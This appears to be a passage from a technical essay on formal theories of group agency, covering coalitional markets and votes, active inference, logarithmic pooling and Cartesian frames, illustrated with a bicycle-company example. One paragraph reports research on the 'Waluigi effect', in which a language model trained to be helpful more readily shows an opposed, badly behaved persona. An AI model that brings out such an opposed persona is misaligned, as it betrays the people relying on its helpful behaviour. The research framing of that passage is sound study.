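Underbidding is harder to prevent. If the head of sales has a plan that will earn 0.9, he would like to win with a bid of 0.6 and keep the difference. But if the head of finance bids 0.65 for a plan that will earn 0.7, the company picks the worse plan. Oesterheld and colleagues can ignore this because they let every sufficiently fast program bid, so for any plan that reliably earns 0.9, some programs bid almost exactly 0.9. A company with three department heads can't count on such a bid. It could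 instead charge the winner the second-highest bid, which removes the reason to underbid in a single auction. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this would also work for their agent and say they chose the simpler format for convenience.

The theory covers only the reward from the current decision, so it doesn't explain how to pay for a plan whose benefits take ten years to arrive. It also takes the reward as given, but in a company somebody has to decide how well a plan went. If the scooters sell but half the engineers resign, the heads of sales and engineering may disagree about whether the plan succeeded.

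### A vote on values

A market can't settle that dispute, because no future event will reveal whose values were right. One commenter still suggested using markets, drawing on a version of decision theory that represents an agent's preferences with two probability-like measures. Dividing one measure by the other gives the expected utility of an event, and a group could run a market for each measure. The commenter admitted that the second market would be somewhat circular, since its bets would have to pay out according to what the group eventually decided it wanted.

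Ngo prefers a vote, and he takes the method from a proposal about individuals. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) suggest that a person who doesn't know which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament. Each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then cast one vote each. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, as if someone drew one ballot at random.

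Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40 per cent of her confidence to a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pork pie. Another 30 per cent goes to a theory that also counts pigs but not clams, which favours linguine with clams. A theory that counts all animals gets 10 per cent and favours lentil curry. The last 20 per cent goes to a view that forbids pork but allows either of the other dishes. Without bargaining, the pie has a 40 per cent chance of being chosen. But 60 of the 100 delegates strongly object to it, while none strongly object to the curry. Newberry and Ord therefore think the parliament would most plausibly settle on curry, although few delegates rank it first.

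Under ordinary majority voting, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. With a random ballot, those 49 delegates have a 49 per cent chance of winning, so the majority has a reason to offer them something.

### Bargaining before the ballot

Suppose the heads of sales and engineering each have one vote. The head of sales wants scooters and the head of engineering wants cargo bikes. Each assigns 1 to his favourite, 0 to the other's favourite and 0.8 to a compromise, the electric cargo bike. The table shows what each can expect, with the head of sales first.

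| | Engineering votes for cargo bikes | Engineering votes for the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Sales votes for scooters | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.4 |
| Sales votes for the compromise | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |

If both heads switch to the compromise, each gets 0.8, compared with an expected 0.5 if both vote for their favourites. Ngo thinks such deals could also build larger coalitions. Once the two heads agree, they can bargain as a bloc with the head of finance, and the three can then bargain with another company.

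The table also shows why a deal needs enforcement. If the head of engineering votes for the compromise, the head of sales can raise his expectation from 0.8 to 0.9 by voting for scooters. If the head of engineering votes for cargo bikes, the head of sales still does better by voting for scooters, with an expectation of 0.5 instead of 0.4. The same reasoning leads the head of engineering to vote for cargo bikes. A member who can't make a binding promise therefore always does best by voting for their favourite. This makes the random ballot incentive-compatible, but it also keeps the two heads from reaching the compromise unless something enforces it.

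Even if promises are binding, a member can gain by starting from an extreme position. Suppose the company could also close its engineering department and sell imported scooters, which is worth 0.9 to the head of sales and −3 to the head of engineering. The head of sales says he will vote for this option unless they reach a deal. Without a deal, he now expects ½ × 0.9 = 0.45, and the head of engineering expects ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −1.

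The head of sales then proposes a scooter with a small cargo rack, worth 0.95 to him and 0.4 to the head of engineering. Before the threat, the head of engineering would have refused, because he could expect 0.5 without a deal. Now he has good reason to accept. Even the Nash bargaining solution, which divided the cake fairly, now ranks the scooter with the rack above the electric cargo bike, by 0.70 to 0.63.

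If the talks failed, the head of sales would do slightly better by voting for ordinary scooters instead of carrying out his threat. A colleague who knew his real preferences could therefore ignore the threat. But Ngo assumes that members can't check one another's honesty, so they can't rule out that he really wants to close the department. Ngo acknowledges that the random ballot doesn't resist threats once bargaining is allowed.

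The draw may also pick an option almost everyone dislikes. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the imaginary delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. As they point out, real politicians would see through this, but the delegates in a thought experiment know only what the author says they know. Ngo can't use this solution because he assumes, in an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, that subagents understand their situation and pursue their own interests in it. They would presumably notice that the lottery never takes place.

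### Two theorems about honest voting

Ngo notes that the random ballot escapes Arrow's theorem because it leaves part of the decision to chance. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, is more relevant because it deals with dishonest voting. It covers voting rules that leave nothing to chance, let voters rank the options in any order, and can produce at least three different winners. Under any such rule, either one voter always gets his way or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting his preferences.

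In 1977 Gibbard extended the analysis to rules that can use chance. He proved that a rule based on voters' reported rankings can rule out any gain from lying only if it is a lottery over two simple kinds of rule: those in which a single voter's ballot determines the result, and those in which only two options can ever win. If there are at least three options, and an option can never win when every voter prefers some other option to it, the only such rules left are lotteries that pick one voter and choose that voter's favourite. Giving all voters the same influence then requires the random ballot, in which each voter has the same chance of being picked.

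This supports Ngo's use of the random ballot, because it shows that the method isn't just one convenient choice among many. But the electric cargo bike never wins if people vote honestly, since it is nobody's favourite, so each of the two heads expects 0.5 when 0.8 is available. They can reach 0.8 only by bargaining, which makes threats and bluffs worthwhile. Ngo's design can therefore give voters no reason to lie or it can produce compromises, but it can't do both with the same procedure.

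Gibbard's theorems cover procedures in which telling the truth is each voter's best choice whatever the others do. A group has more procedures to choose from if it only needs truth-telling to be best when the others are also truthful, and if its members have roughly accurate beliefs about one another's preferences. These additional procedures are riskier when members know little about one another. Payments can also help, as in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from the pollution simulation, but they require a currency that all the members value, which the parts of a mind may not have.

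### The coalitional agency hypothesis

Ngo concedes that a bare procedure has no beliefs or goals. "I cut, you choose" turns two people's wishes into a division of cake, but it would be odd to say that the procedure wants the cake in two pieces. His three-part design is meant to give a group both beliefs and goals. The prices in the prediction market would be its beliefs, and the result of the vote would be its goal.

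Under the coalitional agency hypothesis, expected utility maximisers who bargained ideally over procedures would, in many cases, arrive at something like this design. If so, groups that start as collections of separate agents would end up with beliefs and goals of their own. Critch's shifting weights give some support to the market, but not to the auction or the vote.

Ngo published the hypothesis in March 2025 and called the work vague and tentative. Nobody seems to have proved it since, or even stated it precisely enough to prove. Ngo later told a critic that the theory needs much more mathematical structure. He suggested studying which structures subagents would converge on, and under what conditions, if they bargained over the kind of coalition to form.

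In some simple cases, a group's members would probably choose something other than a random ballot. Suppose the heads of sales and engineering face two decisions, one about products and one about hiring. Getting his way is worth 0.9 to the head of sales on products and 0.1 on hiring. For the head of engineering, the values are reversed. If they hold a random ballot on each decision, each expects ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5. If each controls the decision he cares about more, both get 0.9. They could also reach 0.9 by trading votes, but each would have to trust the other to keep his promise.

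Dividing up the decisions is the first procedure on Ngo's list, and companies do it all the time. It also avoids a problem that Ngo raises in *Coalitional agency*. The economist Robin Hanson has written about how organisations decay as the boundaries between their parts break down, and Ngo worries that a coalition would encourage this by letting many subagents weigh in on every decision. One of his suggestions is to set clear limits on what each subagent controls. But a company that gives every decision to a different person may have no market price or vote from which to read its beliefs and goals. The hypothesis therefore needs conditions under which members would rather share decisions than divide them.

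### Whether a single agent would do

A commenter argued that coalitions are unnecessary because an individual agent could choose to listen to others. If it committed to following another agent's answer before knowing it, it could behave exactly as a coalition would. Ngo compared this to saying that economics doesn't need companies because individuals could make separate contracts. Ten employees would need 45 contracts to cover every pair, but one personnel policy covers them all. People also fight over what the policy should be, which is hard to see in a list of contracts. The commenter replied that individuals could already have whatever Ngo hopes to get from coalitions.

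The two descriptions may predict the same behaviour while the listening continues. They differ in who can stop the listening, which matters to members who don't trust each other, like the couple in Ngo's marriage example.

Another critic pointed out that some agents have no subagents. A basic chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by a fixed formula. Ngo accepts that the division into subagents has to end somewhere. The smallest subagents would handle very simple tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second, and could have a utility of 1 for picking it up, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over. This is sensible, but it complicates the same-type requirement, since the smallest parts are simple utility maximisers and everything above them is a coalition. A theorist could treat each smallest part as a coalition with one member,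 who holds all the votes.

### Collapse into rule by one member

The same critic thinks coalitions are unstable, because the members may pick a leader at random, turning the group into an ordinary utility maximiser. His biological example is the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of specialised organisms that can't survive alone. The colony looks and behaves so much like one animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. He expects the subagents of any highly optimised agent to become specialised parts that serve a single purpose in the same way.

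Ngo replied that picking a leader at random is very wasteful. In the two-heads example, each head gets an expected 0.5 if the leader cares only about his own favourite, compared with 0.8 from the compromise. Ngo admitted that countries often fall into dictatorship, but said that other countries tend to overtake those that do. Someone else answered that democracies have been dominant only since about the eighteenth century and might not remain so once machines can do most human work. The historical record is too short and too varied to settle the matter.

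In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo considers what could hold a coalition together without an outside enforcer. An agent that breaks its past self's commitments has to ask why its future self should keep the ones it makes now. He thinks many agents might settle on keeping their word for this reason, though he presents this as an idea to investigate. The argument works better within one mind than in a company, where someone who breaks a promise today may leave before anyone breaks a promise to him.

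His design also separates power over the group's beliefs from power over its goals. As with Critch's weights, a member who forecasts well can end up with almost all the money in the market. If vote shares stay fixed, this has little effect on the group's values, because the rich trader controls only the company's beliefs about demand. But if traders can buy votes, one member may eventually control the votes too, and the company's goal will then be that member's goal.

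### What the group would want

If the coalition survives and the two heads vote without making a deal, scooters and cargo bikes each get a probability of ½. Ngo would treat this whole distribution as the group's goal, rather than only the winning ballot, which would give the company a new goal at every draw, like the countries under the random dictator rule. He would judge each plan by how far its results differ from the distribution. A plan to toss a coin between scooters and cargo bikes matches it exactly, so the company would prefer the toss to either product, as it would under Garrabrant's product rule. This preference violates the independence axiom.

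This goal is stable as long as the votes are, and the auction lets the company act on it if the winning bidder's reward depends on how well the results match the vote. The design would then meet List's conditions for an intentional agent, because prices represent how things are and votes represent how the group would like them to be. The market also mostly meets the belief requirement, since traders can disagree with each other and with the price.

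Once bargaining starts, it is less clear whose goal the vote expresses. The threat to close the engineering department did not change what the two heads wanted, but it could change the company's goal from an electric cargo bike to a scooter with a rack. An observer who knew everything the members wanted could not identify the company's goal without also knowing who had bluffed and who had believed the bluff.

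## Treating agents as probability distributions

Ngo's idea that a coalition's goal is a probability distribution comes from active inference, which treats goals as a kind of expectation. If beliefs and goals are both probabilities, a theorist can describe a person, a department or a company with a single probability distribution over outcomes, and can model the formation of a group by combining its members' distributions.

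### Goals as fixed expectations

Active inference developed from predictive processing, a theory of perception in which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself only where the predictions are wrong. In the AXRP interview, Kulveit uses a cup of tea to explain how the same process could produce action. Suppose someone expects to be holding a cup in a few seconds, but her hand is empty. She could remove the error by giving up the expectation or by picking up the cup. To pick it up, her brain works out what position her muscles would most likely be in if she were about to hold the cup, and moves them there.

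An agent that cared only about avoiding prediction errors would tend to make its surroundings more predictable, whether or not that helped it. Active inference gives agents more useful goals by assuming that some expectations can't change. In Kulveit's example, evolution has fixed our expectation of staying warm, so someone who gets cold can't revise it. Over time, she learns that she usually wears a sweater in cold weather. This expectation then works as a goal, and she picks up a sweater on her way out.

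The surprise of an observation *o* is −log *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability the agent gives it. Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, explain that an active-inference agent prefers actions that will teach it something and actions that will lead to the observations it is set to expect. An agent with nothing left to learn picks the action with the highest expected log *p*(*o*), so it maximises expected utility with log *p*(*o*) as the utility function. Ngo therefore regards expected utility maximisation as a special case of active inference. If an agent gives warmth a fixed probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1, their utilities are −0.11 and −2.30 (using natural logarithms).

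Daniel Filan, who interviewed Kulveit for AXRP, doubted that beliefs and desires could be so alike. A belief that doesn't match the world should change, but when a desire doesn't match, the world should change. He pointed out that someone who expects to see a cup in her hand shouldn't settle for a picture of one. Kulveit answered that the brain fills in the details of a movement much as it fills in the details of an expected image. This explains how an expectation could move a hand, but the theory still needs a rule for which expectations should give way to evidence. It therefore still separates beliefs from goals, by whether an expectation can change.

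Kulveit likes active inference because it is an attempt to express everything as one type of thing, roughly "beliefs". Such a theory could easily meet the same-type requirement. He also likes the versions closest to neuroscience, in which predictions and control run in both directions between higher and lower levels. But he considers the mathematics unfinished and compares it to physics in the 1920s, when physicists were still working out quantum mechanics. He also suspects that the attempt to explain all living things this way may be too ambitious.

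Ngo's complaint about the lack of strategy within an agent still applies. If a person expects to finish a report tonight and also expects to be in bed by ten, neither expectation can exaggerate its confidence or make a deal with the other. Ngo intends his markets, auctions and votes to fill this gap.

### Groups with a boundary

In active inference, a Markov blanket separates an agent from its surroundings. The blanket is a set of states, and given those states, the inside and the outside are statistically independent, so studying the outside reveals nothing more about the inside. The outside affects the inside through the blanket's sensory states, and the inside affects the outside through its active states. For the bicycle company, the sensory states might include sales figures and customers' letters, and the active states might include prices and new products. The boundary is only approximate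 if the head of sales also hears from customers informally, in ways these states don't capture.

According to the free energy principle, the general theory behind active inference, we can describe any system that maintains such a boundary as if it were minimising surprise. (Strictly, it minimises "free energy", a quantity that is never less than the surprise and is easier to calculate.) Blankets can also be nested, as cells form organs, organs form bodies and people form groups, so the same description applies to composites and their parts. But this is a permissive answer to the attribution requirement. The contents of a sealed bottle arguably have a stable boundary too, and treating them as an agent doesn't help us predict them.

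The principle also doesn't tell us what a particular group expects or wants. Waade and colleagues tried to find out by studying a simulated group as psychologists study a person. The group repeatedly chose one of three levers. The first produced a particular outcome 80 per cent of the time, and the others produced it 20 per cent of the time. One agent passed each result to between 4 and 100 members, who each voted for a lever. Another agent then chose each lever with a probability equal to that lever's share of the votes. The researchers fitted a model of a single agent to the group's choices and estimated how reliably that agent took the action it thought best.

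When the members were identical, the group was exactly as reliable as each of them. When some members were more reliable than others, the group's reliability rose with their average reliability, but less than proportionally. A group that always chose the lever with the most votes was much more reliable than its members, because their random mistakes tended to cancel out. But when the members wanted different outcomes, the group looked very unreliable.

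The result for conflicting members shows the weakness of describing a group this way. Suppose half the members want the outcome and always vote for the first lever, while the other half want to avoid it and divide their votes equally between the other two. The group will choose the first lever half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A single agent that wanted the outcome but often chose carelessly would behave the same way. The single-agent model therefore represents disagreement as noise, so it fails the conflict requirement. Waade and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between models that produce the same behaviour. They also set up the Markov blanket by hand, so the simulation doesn't show how a group could acquire one.

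A more technical criticism is that active-inference agents may form a larger agent of the same kind only under special conditions. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) compares a collection of such agents with a spin glass, a physicist's model of many small magnets that influence one another's direction. For specially designed agents the match is exact, and the collection as a whole carries out a form of probabilistic inference. But the match is "very fragile", and simple changes to the agents' models or interactions break it. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* describes a similar limitation in earlier work, where patterns emerged from a group only when all its members had the same model with the same parameters. The department heads of the bicycle company don't meet that condition, because they disagree about the demand for scooters. So a theorist has to show case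 by case that a group of active-inference agents is itself an active-inference agent.

A group may also draw inferences that none of its members could. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) simulates schools of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. Each fish slows down where it is darker and otherwise responds to its neighbours. No fish estimates which way the darkness increases, but the school as a whole finds dark water. If two fish swim at different speeds, the slower one is probably in darker water, and adding the speed of a third fish that isn't in line with them lets an observer estimate which way the darkness increases. Heins combined these differences in speed into one belief for the whole school and used it to help predict where the school would go.

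With 64 fish, the estimated direction closely matched the true direction at the centre of the school, with an average score of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. With 256 fish, the score was 0.54, partly because the direction varied across the school. The estimates also became overconfident as schools grew. With 128 fish, the squared errors of the local estimates averaged about three times what their stated uncertainty implied.

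The school is a good example for the belief requirement because the whole has a belief that no part has. But as Heins says, it is still a hypothesis that the movements of the fish carry out this inference. Also, in the model, only the school is an agent that draws inferences, so the model does not show how to build one such agent out of others.

### Two ways to combine distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper by Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Ngo, represents an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, each with a probability above zero. The agent favours the outcomes to which it gives high probability. For example, an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to seeing itself pet one. An agent's behaviour is a random draw from its distribution.

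In most of the paper, the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability, as in active inference. Lee and colleagues also justify this choice by noting that developers train language models to give the highest possible log probability to the text in their training data. On this view, training has pushed such a model to maximise log probability.

Suppose *n* agents have distributions *P*₁ to *Pₙ* and weights β₁ to βₙ that add up to one. The linear pool is their weighted average,

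*P*(*o*) = β₁*P*₁(*o*) + … + βₙ*Pₙ*(*o*).

The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities instead,

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × *Pₙ*(*o*)^βₙ / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the results add up to one.

The linear pool is the result of picking one member at random and letting it act, so it matches the random ballot. The logarithmic pool is a geometric average, so it gives a low probability to anything that one member considers very unlikely, and a member who could give an outcome zero probability would have a veto. We get the logarithmic pool by taking Harsanyi's weighted sum of the members' log probabilities and turning the total back into a distribution.

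Suppose the heads of sales and engineering now both favour the electric cargo bike, but sales still prefers scooters to ordinary cargo bikes and engineering prefers the reverse. The table shows their distributions and the two pools with equal weights.

| | Electric cargo bikes | Scooters | Cargo bikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Engineering | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
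| Logarithmic pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 |

For the logarithmic pool, the geometric averages are 0.90, 0.04 and 0.04. These add up to 0.98, and dividing each by 0.98 gives the last row. The electric cargo bike gets a higher probability than either head gave it, because each head considers the other's second choice very unlikely.

### Who gains from joining

Lee and colleagues say that an agent benefits from joining a group if it expects more utility when the pool decides than when it acts alone. They call the difference the welfare gap,

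Δᵢ = Σ *P*(*o*) log *Pᵢ*(*o*) − Σ *Pᵢ*(*o*) log *Pᵢ*(*o*),

where each sum runs over all the outcomes. In the example, the head of sales expects −0.3595 from the logarithmic pool and −0.3751 alone, so he gains about 0.016. The head of engineering gains the same amount. For each of them, the higher probability of an electric cargo bike is worth 0.044, while the shift from their second choice to their third costs 0.029.

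Suppose they are less sure about the electric cargo bike, and their distributions are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The logarithmic pool is about (0.634, 0.183, 0.183), and each head loses about 0.068. The pool still makes their favourite more likely, but each head gains only 0.024 from this because the gap between their first and second choices is now smaller. Each loses 0.091 from the shift in probability from their second choice to their third.

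Another way to write the welfare gap shows what separates these cases:

Δᵢ = *H*(*Pᵢ*) − *H*(*P*) − KL(*P*‖*Pᵢ*).

*H* is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the pool is from the agent's own distribution and is never negative. So an agent gains only if the pool's entropy is lower than the agent's by more than the divergence. For the confident heads, the gap is 0.375 − 0.339 − 0.020 = 0.016. For the less confident heads, it is 0.898 − 0.911 − 0.055 = −0.068, because their pool has higher entropy than they do.

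If there are only two possible outcomes, two agents who disagree can never both gain. Suppose an agent gives the first outcome a probability of *xᵢ* and the logarithmic pool gives it *x*. The welfare gap is then

Δᵢ = (*x* − *xᵢ*) × log(*xᵢ* / (1 − *xᵢ*)).

The pool's probability always lies between those of the two agents. If they give scooters probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the pool gives about 0.71. Both agents favour scooters, so the agent at 0.6 gains 0.04 from the higher probability, while the agent at 0.8 loses 0.12 from the lower one. If the two have different favourites, as they would at 0.8 and 0.4, both lose.

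The linear pool can't benefit every member, however many outcomes there are. The average of different distributions is always more spread out than those distributions are on average, which lowers welfare, and its distance from each member's own distribution lowers welfare further. The weighted average of the welfare gaps is therefore below zero, so at least one member must lose. In the table, the linear pool lowers each head's welfare by about 0.042. This raises a difficulty for Ngo's proposal to let a coalition vote by random ballot. If the voters' goals are distributions like these, a random ballot can never leave all of them better off by this measure unless they bargain first.

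With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic pool can benefit everyone. Lee and colleagues prove that suitable distributions exist for any number of agents and any weights, provided no agent has all the weight. In their construction, the agents share a favourite outcome that each considers almost certain, and each has a different second choice.

Agents with different favourites can also gain from pooling. Suppose each of two agents gives 0.3 to its favourite, 0.25 to a shared compromise and 0.15 to each of three other outcomes. Each agent also gives at most about one chance in a million to each of the other's four remaining outcomes. The pool gives the compromise a probability of about 0.99, and each agent gains about 0.09, although its favourite has become very unlikely. This looks like a reasonable bargain, since both agents have swapped a wide spread of outcomes for a near-certain one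 that they quite like.

Some agents can't form such a group. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any number of members, there are sets of distributions for which at least one member loses whatever the weights. If every member of a group does gain, any distribution close enough to the group's pool is also the pool of some group whose members all gain.

### Agents inside agents

Like a weighted sum, the logarithmic pool satisfies the composition requirement as long as a department keeps its members' combined weight when it joins a company. If a company has three members with equal weights and the first two form a department, pooling those two gives *P*₁^½ × *P*₂^½ (apart from rescaling). Raising this to their combined weight of ⅔ gives *P*₁^⅓ × *P*₂^⅓, the same as if they had joined individually.

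Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. They give the example of a person who fits in well with a productive group but whose desire to sleep does not.

Suppose the sales distribution of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) is the pool of two colleagues with equal influence. One has the distribution (0.083, 0.734, 0.183) and mostly wants scooters. The other has (0.9989, 0.0009, 0.0002) and wants almost nothing but electric cargo bikes. When sales joins engineering, the company's pool is the same as before and sales still gains 0.016, but the first colleague loses about 1.63 and the second about 0.62. So the company can benefit every department without benefiting everyone in them. If an agent gains, though, any subagents whose distributions are similar enough to its own will also gain.

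We also can't work out an agent's parts from its distribution. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution in their model is the logarithmic pool of as many different subagents as we like. For two subagents with equal weights, we can choose any distribution *Q* for one and make the other proportional to *P*²/*Q*. For example, an agent that gives three outcomes a probability of ⅓ each could be the pool of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.11, 0.22, 0.67). An observer can't tell whether this agent has no preference or contains two subagents with opposite preferences.

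This flexibility is a serious weakness for the attribution requirement, although Lee and colleagues present it as an advantage because a person may have any number of overlapping desires. Their theory can describe any agent as containing a subagent that wants to close the engineering department, as long as another subagent offsets it. Requiring all the subagents to gain would rule out many such descriptions, but it wouldn't show that the subagents in the remaining descriptions exist.

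The same problem limits what the theory can show about language models. Lee and colleagues apply it to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful seems to make the opposite character easier to bring out. They prove that if the weight of a helpful persona increases but the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same, then under certain conditions the weight of an opposed persona must rise to offset the change. They also argue that bringing out the opposed persona and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than only strengthening the helpful one. But they caution that these personas are names for components of a probability model, and that the analysis doesn't identify a mechanism in any real model.

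### Expecting and wanting

The theory assumes that an agent wants what it expects, which doesn't fit people very well. The bicycle company's head of finance wants strong demand for scooters but gives it a probability of only 0.4. If this is her distribution, the theory implies that she prefers weak demand and would gain from a pool that gave weak demand a higher probability. The assumption also treats people who have nothing to do with each other as a group. Suppose two strangers in different cities are forecasting the same day's weather, and their probabilities for sun, rain and snow are (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). They have the same distributions as the confident department heads, so they also count as agents who would benefit from merging.

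Ordinary active inference partly solves this problem. In Waade and colleagues' simulation, for example, each agent's fixed preferences are separate from its beliefs about what the levers do. The head of finance could then have a fixed expectation of profit and a changeable belief that scooters won't sell.

Lee and colleagues also begin with a more general model, in which an agent's utility can be any function of the outcome. In one of their proofs, each agent is almost certain of its own outcome but wants the next agent's outcome. The logarithmic pool makes all the outcomes equally likely, so every agent gains. But the pool combines only the agents' probabilities, so a group of such agents would also need a rule for combining their utilities. The impossibility results for groups whose members disagree about the facts would then apply.

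Another problem is that the welfare measure rewards certainty. An agent's expected log probability is highest when its favourite outcome is certain. An agent with the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) expects −0.898 when it acts alone, but it would get −0.511 if it always chose its favourite. It gets the lower figure only because the model assumes that it acts by drawing at random from its distribution. If it could choose its favourite every time, no group could offer it anything better. The gain of 0.016 for the heads of sales and engineering therefore comes from the pool choosing less randomly than they do, and each of them could have gained more by acting alone and always choosing their favourite.

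A theorist could instead treat an agent's distribution as a target to match, as Ngo does with the result of his coalition's vote. But each agent would then do best by following its own distribution, so none would gain from joining agents that differ from it. Lee and colleagues' positive results thus depend on measuring welfare by expected log probability.

The measure also penalises a group for including someone who has no preference. Suppose the head of sales, with (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), is pooled with equal weight with a colleague who gives each product a probability of ⅓. The pool is about (0.69, 0.21, 0.10), so the company becomes much less likely to build the bike he wants, even though his colleague doesn't mind which product it builds. Under Harsanyi's weighted sum, a member who is indifferent between the options doesn't affect the group's choice.

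Finally, the logarithmic pool is not incentive-compatible. If the less confident head of sales reports (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) instead of his true (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the pool gives the electric cargo bike a probability of about 0.90. This turns his loss of 0.068 into a gain of about 0.25. The head of engineering also gains, because they have the same favourite. If they had different favourites, each would have a reason to exaggerate at the other's expense. Lee and colleagues' model does not include such reports, because it combines the agents' true distributions. It can therefore represent members who want different things, but not the strategic behaviour that Ngo found missing from active inference.

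## Rules for joining agents into larger agents

Pooling combines what a group's members want but leaves out what they do to get it. Other formalisms start from actions and are designed to join small systems into larger ones. Two of the main ones use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things compose. In Kulveit's conversation with Claude, Claude suggested that category theory is good at building objects out of others of the same type but may abstract away too much of what agents intend. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to some of these formalisms more than others.

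### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes an agent by its options. A Cartesian frame has a set *A* of things the agent can do, a set *E* of states its environment can be in, and a rule that gives the resulting world, *a* · *e*, when the agent does *a* and the environment is in state *e*. We can write a small frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state of the environment.

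Suppose the bicycle company will launch scooters only if the heads of sales and finance both sign the plan. The head of sales then has this frame.

| | Finance signs | Finance refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales signs** | Launch | No launch |
| **Sales refuses** | No launch | No launch |

The head of finance has the same table with the names swapped. Each is part of the other's environment. To treat them as a team, we have to count both as part of the agent.

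The rule for doing this is the tensor product. The team's options are all the pairs of its members' options, so here there are four. Its environments are harder to find. For each choice by finance, an environment of the team must pick out a column of the sales table. For each choice by sales, it must pick out a column of the finance table. The two tables must then agree about the result. In symbols, a team environment is a pair of functions *g* and *h* such that

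*a* · *h*(*b*) = *b* ⋆ *g*(*a*)

for every sales option *a* and finance option *b*, where ⋆ is the rule for the finance table.

Only two pairs of functions meet this condition. In the first, each head faces the "other signs" column exactly when the other signs. In the second, each always faces the "other refuses" column. With any other pair, the two tables can contradict each other. For example, if sales faced the "finance signs" column when finance had refused, the sales table could show a launch where the finance table showed none. The team therefore has the following frame.

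| | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Both sign** | Launch | No launch |
| **Only sales signs** | No launch | No launch |
| **Only finance signs** | No launch | No launch |
| **Neither signs** | No launch | No launch |

The second environment looks like a mistake, since nobody else can stop the launch. Garrabrant (2020), in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, gets the same extra column for two players who each have a button that destroys the Earth. The column would be correct if a third person also had a button or, in the company, if the head of engineering also had to sign. The two heads' tables would then be the same as they are now, apart from duplicate columns, so the tensor product includes the extra column whether or not a third person is involved. Garrabrant lets the modeller delete columns from the team's table, as long as the members' own tables still follow from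 what is left. Here she can delete the second column but not the first, because without the first the scooters could never launch.

### What the tensor product requires

The tensor product of two frames is another frame, so frames satisfy the same-type requirement. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* proves that the order of grouping makes no difference, so frames also satisfy the composition requirement, as weighted sums and logarithmic pools can.

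But the result does depend on how much detail the worlds contain. In an example from the same work, Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party. If the worlds record every vote, the team of Jack and Kate faces two environments, one for each way Luke could vote. If the worlds record only whether the party happens, the team's table has six different columns. In some of these columns, one of the three is a dictator, because Jack's and Kate's tables no longer contain enough information to rule this out. Similarly, someone who knew only which products the company launched couldn't work out its voting rule from its department heads' frames.

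The tensor product also fails if the members' powers overlap. If one member can guarantee something that another can prevent, the team has options but no environment in which to use them. Suppose the heads of sales and engineering can each decide what a designer works on. If one assigns her only to scooters and the other only to cargo bikes, no possible world fits both choices. Companies often divide authority this way, and a theory of groups should describe the resulting disputes. To use frames here, a modeller has to decide in advance which instruction prevails, for example by assuming that the designer follows whichever comes first.

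### Subagents

A frame *C* is a subagent of a frame *D* if *C*'s choice, together with something outside *C*, determines which of *D*'s options happens. More exactly, if we ignore duplicate rows and columns, *C*'s environments must be all the pairs (*x*, *f*) of some outside factor *x* and an environment *f* of *D*, with

*a* · (*x*, *f*) = (*a* ∘ *x*) ⋆ *f*,

where *a* ∘ *x* is one of *D*'s options and ⋆ is now the rule for *D*. When the head of sales is a subagent of the two-person team, *x* is whether finance signs, and *a* ∘ *x* is the pair of their choices.

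The definition also covers an agent that has made a commitment. In Garrabrant and colleagues' example, a driver can take a seaside road, a highway or a country road. If she rules out the country road, she becomes a subagent of her earlier self, with the same environment and fewer options. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every case of subagency combines membership of a team with a commitment, either of which may be trivial. For example, suppose the company promises never to make children's bikes. Its head of sales is then a member of the company after the promise, and that company is a subagent of the company before the promise.

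The tensor product treats groups as agents with options of their own. The two heads together can guarantee a launch, although neither can alone. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with Arrow's theorem, in which the group and its members rank the same alternatives. But frames don't meet the attribution requirement. The tensor product depends only on what people could do together, so the two strangers with their coins also form a team.

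### Adding beliefs and goals to frames

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* largely supports Kulveit's view that frames suit actions better than beliefs or goals. It describes the theory as an account of agents' options, to which someone might later add utility functions and facts about what agents actually do.

Frames do represent one kind of knowledge, because an agent's options show what it can observe. Someone who can't see the weather can either take an umbrella or leave it. If she can see the weather, she can also take the umbrella only in rain or only in sunshine. However, frames can't represent the head of finance giving strong demand a probability of 0.4.

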